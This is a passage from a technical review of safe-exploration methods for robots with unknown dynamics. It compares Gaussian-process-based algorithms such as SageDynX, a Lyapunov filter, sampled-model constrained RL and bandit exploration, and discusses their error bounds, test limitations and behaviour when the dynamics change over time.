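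Prajapat and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this after finitely many updates and stays within all limits throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume bounded noise, a known RKHS norm bound and Lipschitz dynamics. They also assume that someone supplies the first safe set, and that this set is robustly invariant for every function in F₀ and lets the robot move between any two states in it.

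One difficulty is that a robot with unknown dynamics cannot steer exactly to the state it wants to measure. Suppose a plan, simulated with one function from Fₙ, passes through a state where the GP's error band is at least ε_d wide. If the real robot stays close to the simulated path, it collects data near that state. If it strays further than bands of width ε_c and the noise could explain, the band must have been wider than ε_c somewhere on the way, and the robot has collected data there. The two widths are related by

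ε_d = ε_c + L_w·(1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)ᴴ⁻¹)·(ε_c + w̄)

where w̄ is the noise limit, L limits how much the dynamics stretch distances per step, and L_w limits how quickly the band's width changes from state to state. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1 and the 31-step horizon of the tests, ε_d is about 19ε_c + 18w̄. Exploration ends when no reachable band is ε_d wide, so even a tiny ε_c can leave bands 18 times as wide as the largest disturbance.

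Exploring everything also wastes time on states the task does not need. SageDynX, the task-oriented version, computes an upper bound on the achievable reward from the optimistic plans and a lower bound from the pessimistic ones, and stops exploring when the two bounds are close. It replans as soon as it has informative data, and it always has a safe path back to the invariant set but does not have to take it.

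Prajapat and colleagues also derive a minimum number of measurements that any such algorithm needs. For the squared exponential kernel and a state with n coordinates, their own requirement matches this minimum except for the power of ln(1/ε), which is 2n instead of n/2. For n = 6 and ε = 0.01, the difference is a factor of about 900,000, ignoring constants.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulations of a drone following a heart-shaped path and a car driving around a track, with ten random seeds each. They observed no constraint violations. SageDynX's accumulated tracking error, relative to a controller that knew the dynamics, was about a tenth of the error for either a controller that never learned or one that explored before pursuing the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds, about half a time step.

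The tests do not check the stated probability. The planner represented Fₙ by 15 sampled functions. The theory requires tighter limits to compensate for so few samples, but Prajapat and colleagues left out this tightening and chose the number of samples by how well the samples covered the reachable states. The drone's model was also easier to learn than a general function because it was a sum of 21 fixed features with unknown weights.

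### Exploration behind a Lyapunov condition

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* checks only one step ahead, which takes much less computation. The designer supplies a linear model, a linear controller that stabilizes it, and a function V = xᵀPx that measures the distance from the target. At each step, a quadratic program finds the input closest to the linear controller's that makes V decrease at a set rate under every model error within the GP's bounds. If no input achieves this, a slack variable relaxes the condition at a penalty.

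The paper describes this program as maximizing information gain, but its optional term for seeking uncertain states depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every input and cannot affect the choice of input. The exploration comes from a separate rule that picks target states.

The invariance theorem covers only steps without slack, and slack is unavoidable near the target. At the target, V is already zero and the condition includes a positive allowance for discretization error, so no input can satisfy the condition. Requiring the next value of V not to exceed its value on the boundary would be enough to keep the state inside an ellipsoid.

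In a simulated system with two coordinates, the certified set grew by 27.7% over 12 rounds without a violation. But in the first three rounds, the GP's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at only 37% of test points, so the initial set relied on error bounds that were too narrow. In the fourth round, the intervals covered every test point, and from then until the last round the set grew by only 3%.

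The other test, also in simulation, used three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. The filtered controller had no violations in about 2,000 seconds. Without the filter, one level fell to 44.8%, so the test shows that the filter can prevent a slight violation but gives little evidence about severe ones.

### Constraints on sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits an expected cost instead of the state. Its algorithm draws M functions from the GP prior before learning begins. After each episode, it clips the functions to the GP's updated error bounds. It then looks for the control policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a tightened limit under all M functions.

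A further constraint enforces exploration by requiring the policy to pass through states with at least a certain total uncertainty. This constraint has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it, and learning stops when no safe policy can. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within its limit d in every episode and the final policy is nearly optimal among those the robot could safely discover.

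A limit d on expected cost still allows individual trajectories to exceed d. But if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each step outside the safe set, then by Markov's inequality the probability of leaving the set during an episode is at most d.

The drawback is the tightening, which equals ζ·√n·T²·C/s for n state coordinates, T steps, noise of standard deviation s and a cost of at most C per step. Here ζ is the distance within which at least one sampled function must match the true one. With n = 2, T = 100, s = 0.1 and C = 1, the tightening is about 141,000ζ, so d = 0.05 requires ζ to be below 0.0000004. Such a small ζ requires a very large number of samples. With a norm bound of 3 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives more than 37,000 functions before including the term that grows as ζ shrinks.

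The tests used 30. In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm never violated the limit over five seeds, while a version that checked only the GP's mean violated it on both tasks. The main experiments also redrew the model error at every step, which Vignola and colleagues acknowledge their theory does not cover. Drawing whole functions from the prior instead gave similar rewards on the same tasks, also without violations.

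The idea of checking several models was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to avoid an obstacle and received commands 60 times per second. Five neural networks, first trained on recorded drives, replaced the GP. The car improved on its initial policy and kept its average cost within the limit over three runs. This is evidence that the idea works on hardware, but the GP theorems do not apply to neural networks. The method also needs someone to return the car to the start after each episode.

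### Exploring only when the filter fails

The method that Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* needs neither a backup controller nor an initial model. The robot uses a barrier-function filter while some input is provably safe. When none is, it applies the input that would increase the barrier function h fastest under the most favourable plausible model, measures the result and updates the GP.

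When the filter fails, the robot is still some distance from the boundary of the safe set, and its speed is limited, so it needs a minimum time to leave. The sampling interval must be short enough for the robot to collect the measurements the filter needs to recover within that time. (The printed condition has the inequality reversed.) The argument relies on prior knowledge of a barrier function that is valid for the unknown dynamics with a known margin.

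In one simulation each of a car and a quadrotor, with a sampling interval of 0.00001 seconds, the filter recovered after about six seconds for the car and two for the quadrotor, and both stayed safe. At lower sampling rates some runs failed, though fewer than with random exploration. The quadrotor's thrust limit was 15,000, or about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is m/s², so the test hardly constrained the motors.

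### One error bound for all updates

In each of these loops, earlier data determine where the robot measures next. The measurements are therefore not independent, and a planner that searches for safe plans favours places where the model's errors make plans look safe. An error bound for one data set chosen in advance does not cover this. Using a separate bound for each update also weakens the overall guarantee. If each of 20 updates has a 95% bound, the union bound on the probability that at least one fails is 20 × 5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing.

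Prajapat et al. and Vignola et al. use bounds that hold simultaneously at all updates with probability 1 − δ. The bounds remain valid even if the robot chooses each input based on all earlier data, as long as it cannot predict the noise in the next measurement. Because the bounds hold simultaneously, the controller can intersect those from successive updates, so a plan that was safe before an update remains safe after it.

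The Lyapunov method instead divides a total risk among the steps of a finite run. Its formula for β resembles the one Vignola and colleagues use for all updates, but the water tank test used β = 2.797. This equals √(2 ln(3/0.06)), the Gaussian bound for three tanks at a single state with a total risk of 6%. It has no term for the norm or for the information in the data, so it is not a bound for all states and updates.

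All these bounds also assume a fixed kernel. If the robot refits the kernel's hyperparameters while exploring, as the Lyapunov method allows, the guarantee no longer follows.

### When the dynamics change

Wear, a new payload or a change in the wind can make old data misleading. Suppose a quadrotor measures a constant offset 100 times and gets zero each time, with κ = 0.04 and σ² = 0.01, and then picks up a package that changes the offset to 0.2. After ten more measurements, the GP's estimate is only 0.018. The error is 19 posterior standard deviations, because the variance is computed as if all 110 measurements came from the same function.

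None of the four exploration methods allows for dynamics that change over time. SageDynX's drone test includes wind, but only as a constant. The water tank model uses the GP to represent leaks and drifting valve coefficients, but the GP is a fixed function of the water levels, so it cannot follow a leak that grows. The safety proof for SageDynX also depends on Fₙ never gaining functions. If the dynamics drift, the intersection of old and new error bounds may exclude the true function or even be empty.

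Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, add a second term to the error bound, which becomes

βσ(z) + ξ·(total change in f over the retained episodes)

The change is measured in the RKHS norm, and the factor ξ grows with the number of retained episodes. The method limits the second term by either emptying the data set at regular intervals or keeping only the most recent episodes. When the motor suddenly weakened in a simulated pendulum task, both versions recovered, but a model trained on all the data did not.

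These results concern reward rather than safety limits, and the bound is too loose to certify a safe set. With a prior variance of 1, noise of standard deviation 0.1, ten retained episodes and an information gain of 10, ξ is about 2,000, so a total change of only 0.01 in the norm adds 20 to the error bound.

How much data to keep depends on the speed of the drift. If an offset changes by 0.0001 per step and each measurement has noise of 0.1, averaging the last 100 measurements gives an error of about 0.010 from noise and 0.005 from drift. Averaging only ten raises the noise error to 0.032, and averaging 1,000 raises the drift error to 0.05.

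Gradual forgetting avoids a sharp cutoff. *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2016) compared it with periodic resets for the simpler problem of finding the maximum of a changing function. In the version that *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) calls back-to-prior forgetting, each step multiplies the posterior variance by λ and adds (1 − λ) times the prior variance. With λ = 0.99, the variance at a place the robot has not visited for 100 steps is 63% of the way back to its prior value. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar effect by making time an input of the kernel. Its algorithm tracks a changing set of safe settings without needing to detect the change, and it stayed safe in a case study with gas compressors.

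Forgetting can shrink the certified set while a robot is moving inside it. A state that once had a safe plan may lose it, so the robot has to return to well-known states before its data about the way back become too old to rely on. A sudden change leaves no time to return. In the payload example, the average of ten new measurements differs from the old estimate by about six standard errors, so a monitor running at ten updates per second could detect the change within a second. Until then, the robot flies with a certificate computed for the vehicle before the change, and only a margin that the designer reserved in advance can protect it.
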